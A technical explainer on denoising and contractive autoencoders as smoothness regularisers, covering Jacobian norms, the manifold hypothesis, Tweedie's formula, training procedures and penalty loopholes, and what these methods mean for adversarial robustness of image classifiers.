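# Contractive and denoising autoencoders as local smoothness regularisers, and what they do for adversarial robustness

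## What it means to resist a change in the input

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder f maps an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, to a representation h = f(x), and its decoder g maps h back to the input space, giving the reconstruction r(x) = g(f(x)). Training adjusts the weights of both parts until a loss L(x, r(x)) is small on average over a set of examples. For real-valued inputs, the loss is usually the squared distance ‖x − r(x)‖². The examples need no labels because each input is its own target. The reconstruction itself is often of little interest. As Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville explain in *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, the hope is that learning to copy the input will give h useful properties, so that the encoder can feed a classifier or some other model.

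Two autoencoder variants train the network to be less sensitive to changes in its input. A denoising autoencoder (DAE) receives a randomly corrupted copy of an input x and learns to reconstruct the original. A contractive autoencoder (CAE) receives x uncorrupted, and its loss penalises the squared derivatives of the encoder at the training points. Researchers introduced the DAE in 2008 and the CAE in 2011 to learn features for classifiers. It is harder to establish whether the same insensitivity protects a classifier from someone who deliberately alters its inputs.

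Denoising is now best known from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) traces the connection between these models and DAEs, and points out that today's networks commonly predict the noise, or a mixture of noise and data, instead of the clean image. Many diffusion models work in the representation space of a pretrained autoencoder, which *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) calls the standard strategy for diffusion transformers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, which keep most hidden units at or near zero, to extract millions of features from the activations of language models.

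### Why copying is not enough

If h has fewer components than x, the encoder has to discard some information, and training pushes it to discard whatever matters least for reconstruction. With a linear decoder and squared error, the autoencoder finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

Many applications instead call for an overcomplete representation, with more hidden units than inputs, because it can hold a richer set of features. Plain reconstruction is then an inadequate training objective, because the network can copy its input without learning useful features. With 784-pixel images and 1,000 linear hidden units, for example, the encoder can store each pixel in its own unit and leave 216 units idle, and the decoder can read the pixels back. The reconstruction error is then zero on every possible input, including random static,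 but h is only a copy of x. A narrow representation does not fully rule out this kind of failure either. *Autoencoders* gives the extreme case of a one-dimensional code, in which a very powerful encoder assigns the number i to the i-th training example and the decoder looks the example up, though it adds that this does not happen in practice.

A regulariser is any addition to training that makes the trivial copy a bad solution. DAEs change the task by corrupting the input, so a network that copies its input also reproduces the corruption, which increases the loss. CAEs penalise the encoder's sensitivity to its input. *Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011), which introduced the method, points out that this penalty would be useless alone, because an encoder that gives every input the same h has no sensitivity but also preserves no information. The penalty therefore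 has to be combined with the reconstruction loss, which opposes it.

### Measuring sensitivity

For an encoder with n inputs and m hidden units, the Jacobian J_f(x) is the m × n matrix of partial derivatives ∂h_j/∂x_i at the point x. It predicts the response to a small change δ:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J_f(x)δ.

The prediction is exact only in the limit of an infinitesimal change. For a finite perturbation, its accuracy depends on how much f curves over that distance.

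The singular value decomposition of a matrix J gives a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value, which is the distance the predicted output moves for a step of length 1 in that direction. Two norms are commonly used to summarise the singular values in one number. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so it measures the response in the worst direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It measures average sensitivity, because for a step u of length 1 in a uniformly random direction in the n-dimensional input space, the mean of uuᵀ is the identity matrix divided by n, so the mean of ‖Ju‖² is ‖J‖²_F / n.

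Suppose J is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1. A unit step along the first axis moves the output by 3, and one along the second axis moves it by 0.1. The largest response to any unit step is the spectral norm, 3. The squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 0.01 = 9.01, so the mean squared response over random directions is 9.01/2, or about 4.5. Taking the square root gives a typical response of about 2.1, which is fairly close to the worst case of 3, but the gap can be much larger when there are thousands of inputs.

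### The data manifold

A regulariser that only reduced sensitivity would reduce it in every direction. Autoencoders smooth some directions and spare others, and the usual explanation rests on the manifold hypothesis. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) states this as the expectation that real data in a high-dimensional space concentrate near a surface of much lower dimension, the data manifold. Random pixel values, for example, almost never look like a photograph or a digit. The paper also allows for data that do not lie exactly on the surface, provided that probability falls off sharply away from it, and for a surface made of several disconnected pieces.

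For example, when a handwritten digit slides up and down in a 784-pixel image, only its vertical position changes, so the images trace a one-dimensional curve through 784-dimensional space. One can draw the tangent direction at any point on the curve as an image that shows which pixels brighten and which darken as the digit starts to move. Most other directions lead off the curve, to images that no sliding digit produces.

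The smoothness term penalises the encoder's sensitivity equally in all directions. The reconstruction term counteracts this penalty only in directions along which training examples differ from their neighbours. If the encoder gave the same h to two digits at slightly different heights, the decoder could not reconstruct both, so f has to stay sensitive along the tangent to the manifold. Across the manifold there are no training examples to distinguish, so the reconstruction term does not counteract the smoothing. The encoder's Jacobian should therefore have a few large singular values, for directions along the manifold, and many small ones. Bengio and colleagues note that the small values are not zero, because these networks are smooth functions and only an exact model of the manifold would ignore the other directions completely.

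The smoothing is also local. *Autoencoders* illustrates this with inputs that are single numbers and training data at a few isolated values. A well-regularised r(x) is nearly flat around each of those values, so slightly wrong inputs return to the right place. But r then has to climb steeply in the gaps to get from one value to the next, and a large enough perturbation will reach the steep part.

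This argument does not use labels. If two classes differ along a direction in which the training images barely vary, smoothing may erase the difference, while the representation stays sensitive to a direction of strong variation even if it is unrelated to the class. The link to classification comes from another assumption, which Bengio and colleagues list separately: different classes occupy different manifolds with sparsely populated regions between them, so small moves along one manifold tend to preserve the class. This assumption is plausible for digits and objects, but it does not follow from the manifold hypothesis alone.

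### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change δ that would make the network assign that label to x + δ while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because an exact solution is hard to find, they used a numerical optimiser that balanced the size of δ against the network's loss on the wrong label. They succeeded on every sample they tried, for all the networks they studied. On the MNIST handwritten digits, two ordinary networks with test errors under 2% fell to zero accuracy on the training images after average changes of about 0.06 per pixel (as a root mean square). By comparison, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made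 the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested a classifier on top of a sparse autoencoder. Fooling it took a somewhat larger average change, 0.086, and they judged it the most resilient of the group, though not immune. This is weak evidence that autoencoders help, because it comes from a single model with neither a denoising nor a contractive objective. A plain linear classifier with fairly strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) required an even larger change, 0.1, but had a test error of 9.4%.

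Any statement about robustness needs a measure of how large the change may be. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, a common limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. A change within this limit can be more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 used in the same comparisons, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for robustness testing, runs attacks in all three norms because testing in one can miss failures in another.

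The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this practical with a fast way to generate them: take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts,

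min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights of the classifier, y for the correct label, L here for the classification loss, and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner part is the attack. They approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps of the same sort and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

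Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size. It is an upper bound on the model's real resistance, since a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 27–64% for robust models under the 8/255 limit, compared with 82–94% on unaltered images, and *Auto-ART* includes a model with a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Even training that targets the worst case therefore leaves a large gap between accuracy on attacked and unaltered images, which gives context for judging methods that do not target it.

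### The textbook contrast, taken apart

According to *Autoencoders*, DAEs make the reconstruction function resist small but finite perturbations of the input, while CAEs make the feature extractor resist infinitesimal ones. This is accurate, but it covers several differences, and a designer could make a separate choice on each. People often repeat it as though it described only one.

One difference between contractive autoencoders (CAEs) and denoising autoencoders (DAEs) is that a CAE smooths the encoder f, while a DAE smooths the whole reconstruction r(x) = g(f(x)), where g is the decoder. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the reconstruction is a product, J_r(x) = J_g(h) J_f(x), with h = f(x). A DAE can therefore produce a stable reconstruction even if its encoder reacts strongly to noise, as long as the decoder cancels the reaction. Part of that stability is lost when the decoder is discarded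 and f is kept as a feature extractor, and Rifai and colleagues gave this as their reason for penalising the encoder directly. Secondary accounts sometimes blur this distinction. For example, the survey by Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) places the DAE's resistance in the encoder. It also writes the contractive penalty as an L2 norm of the Jacobian, in a notation that commonly denotes the spectral norm. The CAE's penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, which reflects average sensitivity across input directions rather than sensitivity in the worst direction.

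The CAE's penalty depends only on the derivatives at the training point, so it can miss large changes farther away. Consider one hidden unit with a single input, h = sigmoid(20x − 10), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At x = 0 the unit is saturated, meaning that its output is on the flat part of the curve, and its derivative is about 0.0009. The linear prediction for a step of 0.5 is a change of less than 0.0005, but the actual change is 0.5, about a thousand times as much. A contractive penalty at x = 0 would therefore be close to zero. A DAE, by contrast, trains on inputs some distance from the original. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of n coordinates moves the input by about σ√n, so noise of 0.1 per pixel displaces a 784-pixel image by roughly 2.8, and hardly any of the corrupted copies are close to the original.

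The DAE also differs from the CAE in imposing smoothness by sampling rather than by formula. It draws one or a few corrupted copies each time it visits an example, and Bengio and colleagues point out that measuring sensitivity in all n directions this way could take n copies. For a single layer of sigmoid units, the CAE's penalty has a closed form that takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error. However, sampling also works with corruptions that have no useful small limit, such as setting randomly chosen pixels to zero. The CAE's coefficient λ sets only how strongly smoothness counts against reconstruction, whereas the DAE's noise level σ governs both the strength of the smoothing and its reach. The difference between sampling and formula narrows for very small Gaussian noise, where the DAE's loss approaches a derivative penalty, though on r and not on f.

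The two methods treat directions of input change in largely the same way, which the textbook sentence omits. Gaussian noise favours no direction, and the Frobenius norm weights all directions equally. Any preference comes from the reconstruction term, which keeps the encoder sensitive to the directions in which the data vary. Unlike the inner step of adversarial training, neither method searches for the change that would most damage a classifier, and usually no classifier exists at this stage. Because reconstruction requires the encoder to stay sensitive along the manifold, small changes to x in some directions still move h a good deal, and an attacker can use those directions.

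## Training a denoising autoencoder

Training a DAE adds one step, the corruption, to the training of an ordinary autoencoder. For each example x, the procedure is:

1. Draw a corrupted copy x̃ from a random process q(x̃ | x), for instance by adding noise to every pixel.
2. Compute the representation h = f(x̃) and the reconstruction r(x̃) = g(h).
3. Compute the loss L(x, r(x̃)), which compares the reconstruction with the clean x.
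4. Adjust the weights of f and g slightly to lower that loss.

Each new visit to x draws new corruption. The objective is therefore an average over both the examples and the noise:

min over f and g of E[ L(x, g(f(x̃))) ].

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) introduced the method with a small network in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. The encoder computes h = s(Wx̃ + b) from the corrupted input x̃, where W is a weight matrix, b is an offset vector and s is the sigmoid function. The decoder has the same form. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they used the cross-entropy loss, which treats each reconstructed value as the probability that the pixel is white.

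Inputs are corrupted only during training, and afterwards the encoder receives clean ones. To build a deeper network, one trains a first DAE, passes the clean examples through its encoder, and trains a second DAE to reconstruct the resulting representations from corrupted versions of them. After a few layers, one adds a classification layer on top and trains the whole network on labelled examples. This last stage, called fine-tuning, starts from the weights the earlier layers have already learned.

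### Kinds of corruption

The 2008 experiments used masking noise, which sets a randomly chosen fraction ν of the input values to zero. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) added two alternatives. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every value. Salt-and-pepper noise picks a fraction ν of the values and sets each to its minimum or maximum, chosen by a coin flip.

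Gaussian noise changes every pixel a little, while masking and salt-and-pepper noise destroy some pixels and leave the rest intact. A network can restore a destroyed pixel only from the pixels around it, so it has to learn how pixels depend on one another. On MNIST digits, masking is milder than salt-and-pepper noise because most of the image is already black, and setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing. Salt-and-pepper noise also turns some black background pixels white.

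When the corruption leaves some pixels unchanged, the loss can give more weight to the corrupted ones. Vincent and colleagues call this emphasis, and tried both doubling the weight of the corrupted pixels and leaving the unchanged ones out of the loss.

### Choosing the noise level by experiment

The denoising loss can't be used to choose the noise level, because it is easiest to reduce when there is no noise. Vincent and colleagues trained stacks of up to three layers at several noise levels, fine-tuned each one for classification, and kept the setting with the lowest validation error. The usual candidates in 2010 were ν = 0, 10, 25 and 40%, or σ = 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. With zero noise the method reduces to stacking ordinary autoencoders, so comparing against that setting isolates the effect of the noise.

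The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified in some of the 2010 results for three-layer networks with masking noise. The digit tasks other than full MNIST have only 10,000 training images each.

| Task | Ordinary autoencoders | DAEs | Chosen ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full training set | 1.40 | 1.28 | 25% |
| MNIST, small training set | 3.46 | 2.84 | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 9.53 | 25% |
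| Digits on random pixels | 11.28 | 10.30 | 40% |
| Digits on photographs | 23.00 | 16.68 | 25% |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 51.93 | 43.76 | 25% |
| Convex or non-convex shapes | 18.41 | 19.06 | 10% |

The gains are largest where the background is a photograph. On the full MNIST set the 95% confidence intervals overlap (each is about ±0.2), and on the shapes the DAE did slightly worse, though not significantly. Deep belief networks, which are also trained layer by layer, did much better than the DAE on digits over random pixels, with an error of 6.73%.

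The exact noise level ν mattered little, as DAEs beat ordinary autoencoders over a wide range of ν in a finer search on the hardest task, rotated digits on photographs. The type of noise mattered more. Salt-and-pepper noise with emphasis lowered the error from 9.53% to 8.76% on rotated digits and from 10.30% to 8.52% on random backgrounds. Gaussian noise did almost as well on rotated digits (8.86%, with σ = 0.3), but its error on random backgrounds was 11.73%, no better than that of ordinary autoencoders.

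Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these figures do not show how much the denoising stage achieved alone. In another experiment, Vincent and colleagues isolated its effect by freezing the layers before any fine-tuning and training a linear classifier on their output. On rotated digits, the classifier's error was 43.47% from raw pixels, 21.74% from the first layer and 10.00% from the third. With random weights in the same architecture, the error rose with each layer, so the improvement came from what the layers had learned.

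The learned weights also depended on the noise. Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image, called a filter. Without noise, most filters on MNIST looked random. As masking increased, some became detectors of small blobs, then of strokes and parts of digits, presumably because filling in a badly damaged image requires evidence from a wider area. On 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 produced edge detectors, whereas ordinary weight decay produced none at any of the ten strengths tried.

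All of these error rates are for uncorrupted test images, so they measure how useful the features are but don't directly measure resistance to altered inputs. To understand that resistance, it helps to know what function the autoencoder is trained to approximate.

### What the best denoiser computes

Suppose the network could represent any function and had unlimited data. For a given corrupted input x̃, many clean inputs x could have produced it, some more probably than others. The network has to commit to a single output a. Writing m for the mean of those clean inputs, E[x | x̃], the expected squared error splits into two parts:

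E[ ‖x − a‖² | x̃ ] = ‖a − m‖² + E[ ‖x − m‖² | x̃ ].

Only the first part depends on a, and it is zero at a = m. The best denoiser is therefore the posterior mean, r*(x̃) = E[x | x̃]. This holds for any kind of corruption. The cross-entropy loss has the same minimiser, so the result also covers the MNIST experiments.

*Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) derives the mean for Gaussian noise and a finite set of equally likely data points. It is a weighted average of the data points, in which each point x_i has a weight proportional to exp(−‖x̃ − x_i‖² / 2σ²). Points closer to x̃ get more weight, and a smaller σ concentrates the weight on the nearest points.

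### The link to the score

For Gaussian noise there is a second way to write the same function. Let p be the distribution of the clean data and p_σ that of the noisy data. The noisy density is a blurred version of the clean one,

p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) N(x̃; x, σ²I) dx,

where N(x̃; x, σ²I) is the Gaussian density centred on x. Differentiating that Gaussian with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ². So the gradient of p_σ is the same integral with this extra factor, and dividing by p_σ turns it into an average over the clean inputs that could have produced x̃:

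∇ log p_σ(x̃) = (E[x | x̃] − x̃) / σ².

Rearranged, this is

r*(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃).

The gradient of a log-density is its score, and it points towards more probable inputs. The best denoiser moves a noisy input in that direction, by σ² times the score of the blurred density. The equation is exact for noise of any size, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses. Statisticians call it Tweedie's formula. According to the history in *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026), Robbins credited a version of it to Tweedie, and Miyasawa found it independently.

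Pascal Vincent brought the idea to autoencoders in 2011. He considered reconstructions of the form r(x̃) = x̃ + σ²ψ(x̃), where ψ is the score of some model density, and showed that minimising the denoising loss is then the same as fitting ψ to the score of p_σ. Alain and Bengio (2014), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution*, dropped the restriction on the form of r and took the limit of small noise, where the blur disappears:

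r*(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x) + terms that shrink faster than σ².

A numerical check on a one-dimensional density computed the best reconstruction, r*(x), at 1,000 points. As σ fell from 1.00 to 0.06, (r*(x) − x)/σ² approached the true score.

The limit requires p to be a smooth density that is positive at x. Data that lie exactly on a thin surface have no such density in the full input space, so only the exact formula applies to them. It still holds because p_σ is smooth even then.

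### The Jacobian of the best denoiser

The posterior mean also determines how strongly the best denoiser responds to a small change in x̃. By Bayes' rule, the density of clean inputs given x̃ is p(x) N(x̃; x, σ²I) / p_σ(x̃). The derivative of its logarithm with respect to x̃ is (x − x̃)/σ² minus the score of p_σ, which by the formula above is (m − x̃)/σ². The x̃ terms cancel and leave (x − m)/σ². Differentiating the mean under the integral then gives

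J_r*(x̃) = (1/σ²) ∫ x (x − m)ᵀ p(x | x̃) dx = Cov(x | x̃) / σ².

*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) gives this derivation in the slightly different scaling that image generators use. In words, the best denoiser is sensitive to exactly those changes in x̃ that affect what is still uncertain about the clean input x. Small changes to x̃ do not alter a feature of the output when x̃ leaves no doubt about that feature of x, but when two values of the feature are about equally likely, a small change makes one of them much more likely and the output changes a lot.

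*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that, for Gaussian data, the best denoiser multiplies deviations from the mean along each principal direction by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the variance of the data in that direction. With σ = 0.5, the denoiser keeps 94% of any change in a direction with variance 4, but only 4% in a direction with variance 0.01. The trained function therefore preserves changes in directions where the variance of the data is well above σ² and dampens changes in the others.

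### Two data points

Gaussian data have the same Jacobian everywhere, which hides how local the smoothing is. An example in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, shows the opposite case. The data take only the values +1 and −1, with equal probability. For a noisy input x̃, the odds of +1 against −1 are exp(2x̃/σ²), and the posterior mean works out as

r*(x̃) = tanh(x̃/σ²).

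With σ = 0.5 this is tanh(4x̃), whose slope is 4 / cosh²(4x̃). The slope is about 0.005 at the data points and 4 midway between them. The covariance formula gives the same numbers. At x̃ = 0, for example, the clean value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1 and the slope is 1/0.25 = 4.

Moving the input from 1 to 0.8 changes the output by less than 0.003, while a step of the same length from 0.1 to −0.1 changes it by 0.76. Extrapolating linearly from the slope at the data point gives a shift of about 0.005 for a move from 1 to 0.1, but the actual shift is 0.62.

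The steep climb raises the loss least when it is midway between the data points, because noisy inputs are rare there. Reducing σ makes the flat parts flatter and the climb steeper. At σ = 0.1, the slope at the midpoint is 100.

The reconstruction error is also zero at the midpoint, since r*(0) = 0, even though 0 is the least probable place between the two data points. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect in two dimensions with a DAE trained on points along a spiral. The vectors r(x) − x pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral and shrank to zero both on the arms and halfway between them. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an input resembles the data.

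### Too little noise and too much

The formulas describe a perfect denoiser, but a real network learns only from the corrupted inputs it is trained on, and with very weak noise these hardly differ from the originals. Copying the input then gives a mean squared error of only σ² per pixel, or 0.0025 at σ = 0.05, so learning anything else can reduce the loss only slightly. This is consistent with Vincent and colleagues' results on natural scenes, where filters trained with weak noise looked like those of an ordinary autoencoder.

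*From Core to Detail* (2026) compares two targets for autoencoders trained on noisy images (σ = 0.05), the clean image and the noisy image itself. The autoencoders had narrow codes of 10 to 500 numbers. For the larger of two architectures, the error on new images ranged from about 0.003 to 0.019, and the choice of target changed it by at most 0.00014. The paper's explanation is that a narrow code lets through little of the noise anyway, at most 12% of it with 500 numbers. Because the bottleneck already regularised these networks, the result does not carry over to overcomplete networks, which model selection mostly favoured in the 2008 experiments.

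Weak noise also leaves the network's behaviour unconstrained a short way from the data. In one of Alain and Bengio's spiral experiments, the reconstruction behaved well close to the spiral but erratically outside it, because too few corrupted examples had landed there. Applying such a network repeatedly can move a point to a stable spot where there are no data. Alain and Bengio report that including enough examples with larger noise typically fixes this.

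Too much noise has the opposite effect, because the posterior mean averages over unrelated inputs. In the two-point example with σ = 1, even the clean input 1 is reconstructed as tanh(1) = 0.76, and with σ = 2 it is reconstructed as 0.24. With images, the average of several plausible originals is blurry. Detail that the noise has made unrecoverable no longer helps to reduce the loss, so training does not push the encoder to keep it in h.

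How much noise a DAE can handle depends on the shape of the data. *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) proves an error bound for data on a manifold of dimension d in a space of dimension D. The bound assumes noise below a fixed fraction of the manifold's reach, which is the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. Under this assumption, a DAE can act as a projection onto the manifold. It removes the part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold but cannot remove the part along it, because the result looks like another valid input. For random noise, the part that remains is of the order of d/D of the total, or roughly 1% for a ten-dimensional manifold in a 784-pixel space, but a change wholly along the manifold would remain in full.

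How easily a denoiser can tell two images apart depends on the noise along the line that joins them, not on the total length of the noise. Suppose two images differ by 1 in each of 25 pixels and are identical elsewhere, so that the distance between them is 5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 moves a 784-pixel image by about 14, almost three times as far. But along the line between the two images, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the midpoint is 2.5 away, or five standard deviations, so a denoiser that had to choose between them would rarely confuse them. Strong noise in many dimensions can therefore be easy to remove, while a much shorter step straight towards the other image would reach the steep part of r.

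No theory yet gives the right σ for a given data set. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) notes that varying the noise during training has helped DAEs learn features at several scales, but calls the principled choice of a schedule largely an open problem. Training a diffusion model avoids the need to pick a single σ, because one network learns to denoise at a range of noise levels.

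### A smooth reconstruction from a sensitive encoder

These results concern r and don't determine whether the encoder or the decoder does the smoothing. In the two-point example, one network could have the encoder f(x) = tanh(4x) and a decoder that returns h unchanged. Another could have the encoder f(x) = x and a decoder that computes tanh(4h). Both have the same r and the same loss, but a classifier built on h benefits from denoising only in the first network.

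In the original networks, the decoder could do only a limited amount of the denoising, since it was a single layer and often reused the encoder's weights. A deep decoder with its own weights can do far more. The training loss doesn't show how much each part contributes, but the encoder can be tested separately. *Demonstrating Superresolution in Radar Range Estimation Using a Denoising Autoencoder* (2025) passed 1,000 noisy versions of each of 101 radar signals through the encoder alone and measured the spread of its output. The output was rescaled first, because an encoder could otherwise appear stable just by producing small numbers. A smaller spread means that the encoder has removed more of the noise.

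### What large denoisers add

Graikos and colleagues found that the best denoisers among modern image generators had the largest Jacobians, which suggests that denoising does more than make functions smoother. They compared three models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: SiT-S, the much larger SiT-XL, and SiT-XL with REPA, an addition to training that aligns the model's features with those of another vision model. They added noise to 100 validation images at several noise levels and estimated the ten largest eigenvalues of each denoiser's Jacobian. They did this by nudging the input in a trial direction, using the resulting change in the output as the next direction, and repeating.

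Models that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, most clearly at high and medium noise. The average denoising error was nearly the same for all three models. The covariance formula suggests a reason, although it holds exactly only for a perfect denoiser. When a noisy image could have come from several different clean images, a small change in the input should change the output a lot, whereas a weaker model produces nearly the same image for all nearby inputs.

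To test whether the eigenvalues themselves matter, Graikos and colleagues trained new SiT-S models with an extra loss term for recovering the clean image from a slightly shifted input. If the shift is random, the term acts as a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of J_r and suppresses the response in all directions. If the shift follows the network's current error, the term favours a strong response in that direction. A perfect denoiser's errors have the same covariance as the clean images given the noisy one, so they lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, and the term amplifies the response along those eigenvectors.

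Graikos and colleagues scored the results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. The baseline scored 59.78. Amplifying the leading directions lowered the FID to 54.43, mild random suppression lowered it to 56.07, and combining the two lowered it to 52.43. Suppression ten times as strong scored 63.19, worse than the baseline. Mild suppression left the ten largest eigenvalues unchanged, so the researchers infer that it weakened only directions irrelevant to the data.

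The case for amplification is weaker than it looks from these numbers. It depended on shifting only the 5% of values where the error was largest. Shifting by the full error gave a score of 59.14, hardly better than the baseline. Amplification with the restricted shift also helped a larger SiT model (41.12 to 36.82) and a network of a different design (60.76 to 55.10). But with mild guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the class label on generated images, suppression alone scored better than amplification alone (27.73 against 29.19).

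## Training a contractive autoencoder

A contractive autoencoder trains on clean inputs, so the task itself does not make it smooth. Smoothness comes from a second term in the objective, which Rifai and colleagues add to the reconstruction loss of every training example:

min over f and g of Σ_x [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J_f(x)‖²_F ].

When the coefficient λ is 0, the model is an ordinary autoencoder, and as λ grows the encoder approaches a constant function.

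The 2011 encoder has the same form as that of the original DAE, a single sigmoid layer h = s(Wx + b). When unit j outputs h_j, the slope of its sigmoid is h_j(1 − h_j). By the chain rule, row j of the Jacobian is this slope times W_j, the vector of weights leading into the unit. Squaring all the entries and adding them up gives

‖J_f(x)‖²_F = Σ_j (h_j(1 − h_j))² ‖W_j‖².

The formula needs only the outputs h, which the encoder has already computed, and the squared length of each weight vector. With n inputs and m hidden units, evaluating it takes on the order of n × m operations, about the same as computing the reconstruction error. In practice it can take fewer, because the squared lengths ‖W_j‖² are the same for every example in a batch and need computing only once. With 784 pixels and 1,000 units, that takes one pass over the 784,000 weights, and each example adds only a few thousand operations.

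Training repeats these steps:

1. Compute h = f(x) and r(x) = g(h) from the clean input.
2. Compute the reconstruction loss L(x, r(x)).
3. Compute the penalty from h and W with the formula above.
4. Add λ times the penalty to the loss, and adjust the weights and offsets slightly to lower the total.

Rifai and colleagues chose λ by the validation error after fine-tuning, as Vincent and colleagues had done for the noise level. They could not use the training loss because it is always lowest at λ = 0.

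### Saturation as a shortcut

A unit's contribution to the penalty falls if its weights shrink or if its output moves towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. For example, a unit with ‖W_j‖² = 4 contributes (0.5 × 0.5)² × 4 = 0.25 when its output is 0.5, but (0.99 × 0.01)² × 4, or about 0.0004, when its output is 0.99. Raising the unit's offset by 4.6 moves its output from 0.5 to 0.99, which cuts its contribution by a factor of more than 600 without changing the weights.

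The reconstruction loss discourages a unit from outputting 0.99 for every input, because a constant output gives the decoder no information about the input. It does allow a unit to output 0.99 for some training images and 0.01 for others, since such a binary feature is useful for reconstruction. The unit's penalty is 0.0004 at both kinds of image, but between them its output has to rise from 0.01 to 0.99. With ‖W_j‖ = 2, this rise takes a distance of 4.6 along the weight vector, and the slope halfway is 0.5, about 25 times the slope at either end.

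Larger weights make this worse while lowering the penalty. If the weights and the offset both double, the outputs at the two images become 0.0001 and 0.9999, and the penalty at each falls from 0.0004 to about 0.0000002. The slope halfway between the images doubles to 1, but this doesn't raise the penalty because the objective evaluates the Jacobian only at the training points.

Saturation isn't always a defect, because a code of nearly binary features can describe an image well, and the encoder really is insensitive to small changes around a saturated point. In later work, however, some classifiers seemed robust only because saturation had left attackers without a useful gradient.

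Recording each unit's output over many examples is one way to check a trained model. A unit that saturates on the same side for all of them carries almost no information. Rifai and colleagues expected the set of saturated units to differ from one example to the next, as a useful code requires.

### Shrinking the code

The penalty has another loophole, which doesn't depend on the sigmoid. Replacing the encoder f(x) by 0.01 f(x) and the decoder g(h) by g(100h) leaves the reconstruction unchanged but makes every derivative of the encoder 100 times smaller, so the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. The representation is no more stable in any useful sense, because a classifier that reads h can multiply it by 100.

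A sigmoid encoder can come close to this solution. Small weights keep its units on the middle part of the sigmoid, which is nearly straight, and a decoder with separate, large weights can undo the shrinkage.

Rifai and colleagues tied the weights so that the encoder could not reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights while the decoder enlarged its own to compensate. The decoder uses Wᵀ, the transpose of the encoder's matrix. With one input, one linear unit, an encoder weight w and a decoder weight w′, the reconstruction is r(x) = w′wx, which is exact when w′w = 1. If the weights are separate, w = 0.01 and w′ = 100 meet this condition with a penalty w² of only 0.0001. If they are tied, the condition becomes w² = 1, so the penalty cannot fall below 1 without reconstruction error.

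Bengio and colleagues mention that tying the weights should also make the decoder contractive, since it shares them with the encoder. Tying doesn't prevent saturation, and it is harder to apply when the encoder and decoder have different architectures. Separate weights require another way to fix the scale of h, such as dividing each unit's output by its standard deviation over the training set before computing the penalty.

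### Weight decay and sparsity

If the encoder is linear, its Jacobian is the weight matrix W at every point, so the contractive penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Rifai and colleagues point out that this is ordinary weight decay. A linear encoder can contract only by having small weights.

With a sigmoid, the penalty also depends on the example. The factor (h(1 − h))² is at most 1/16, so the contractive penalty never exceeds a sixteenth of the summed squared weights, and it reaches that value only when every unit outputs 0.5. The contractive penalty can also fall when the weight decay penalty rises. In the earlier example, doubling the weights cut the contractive penalty by a factor of more than 2,000 but would have quadrupled the weight decay penalty.

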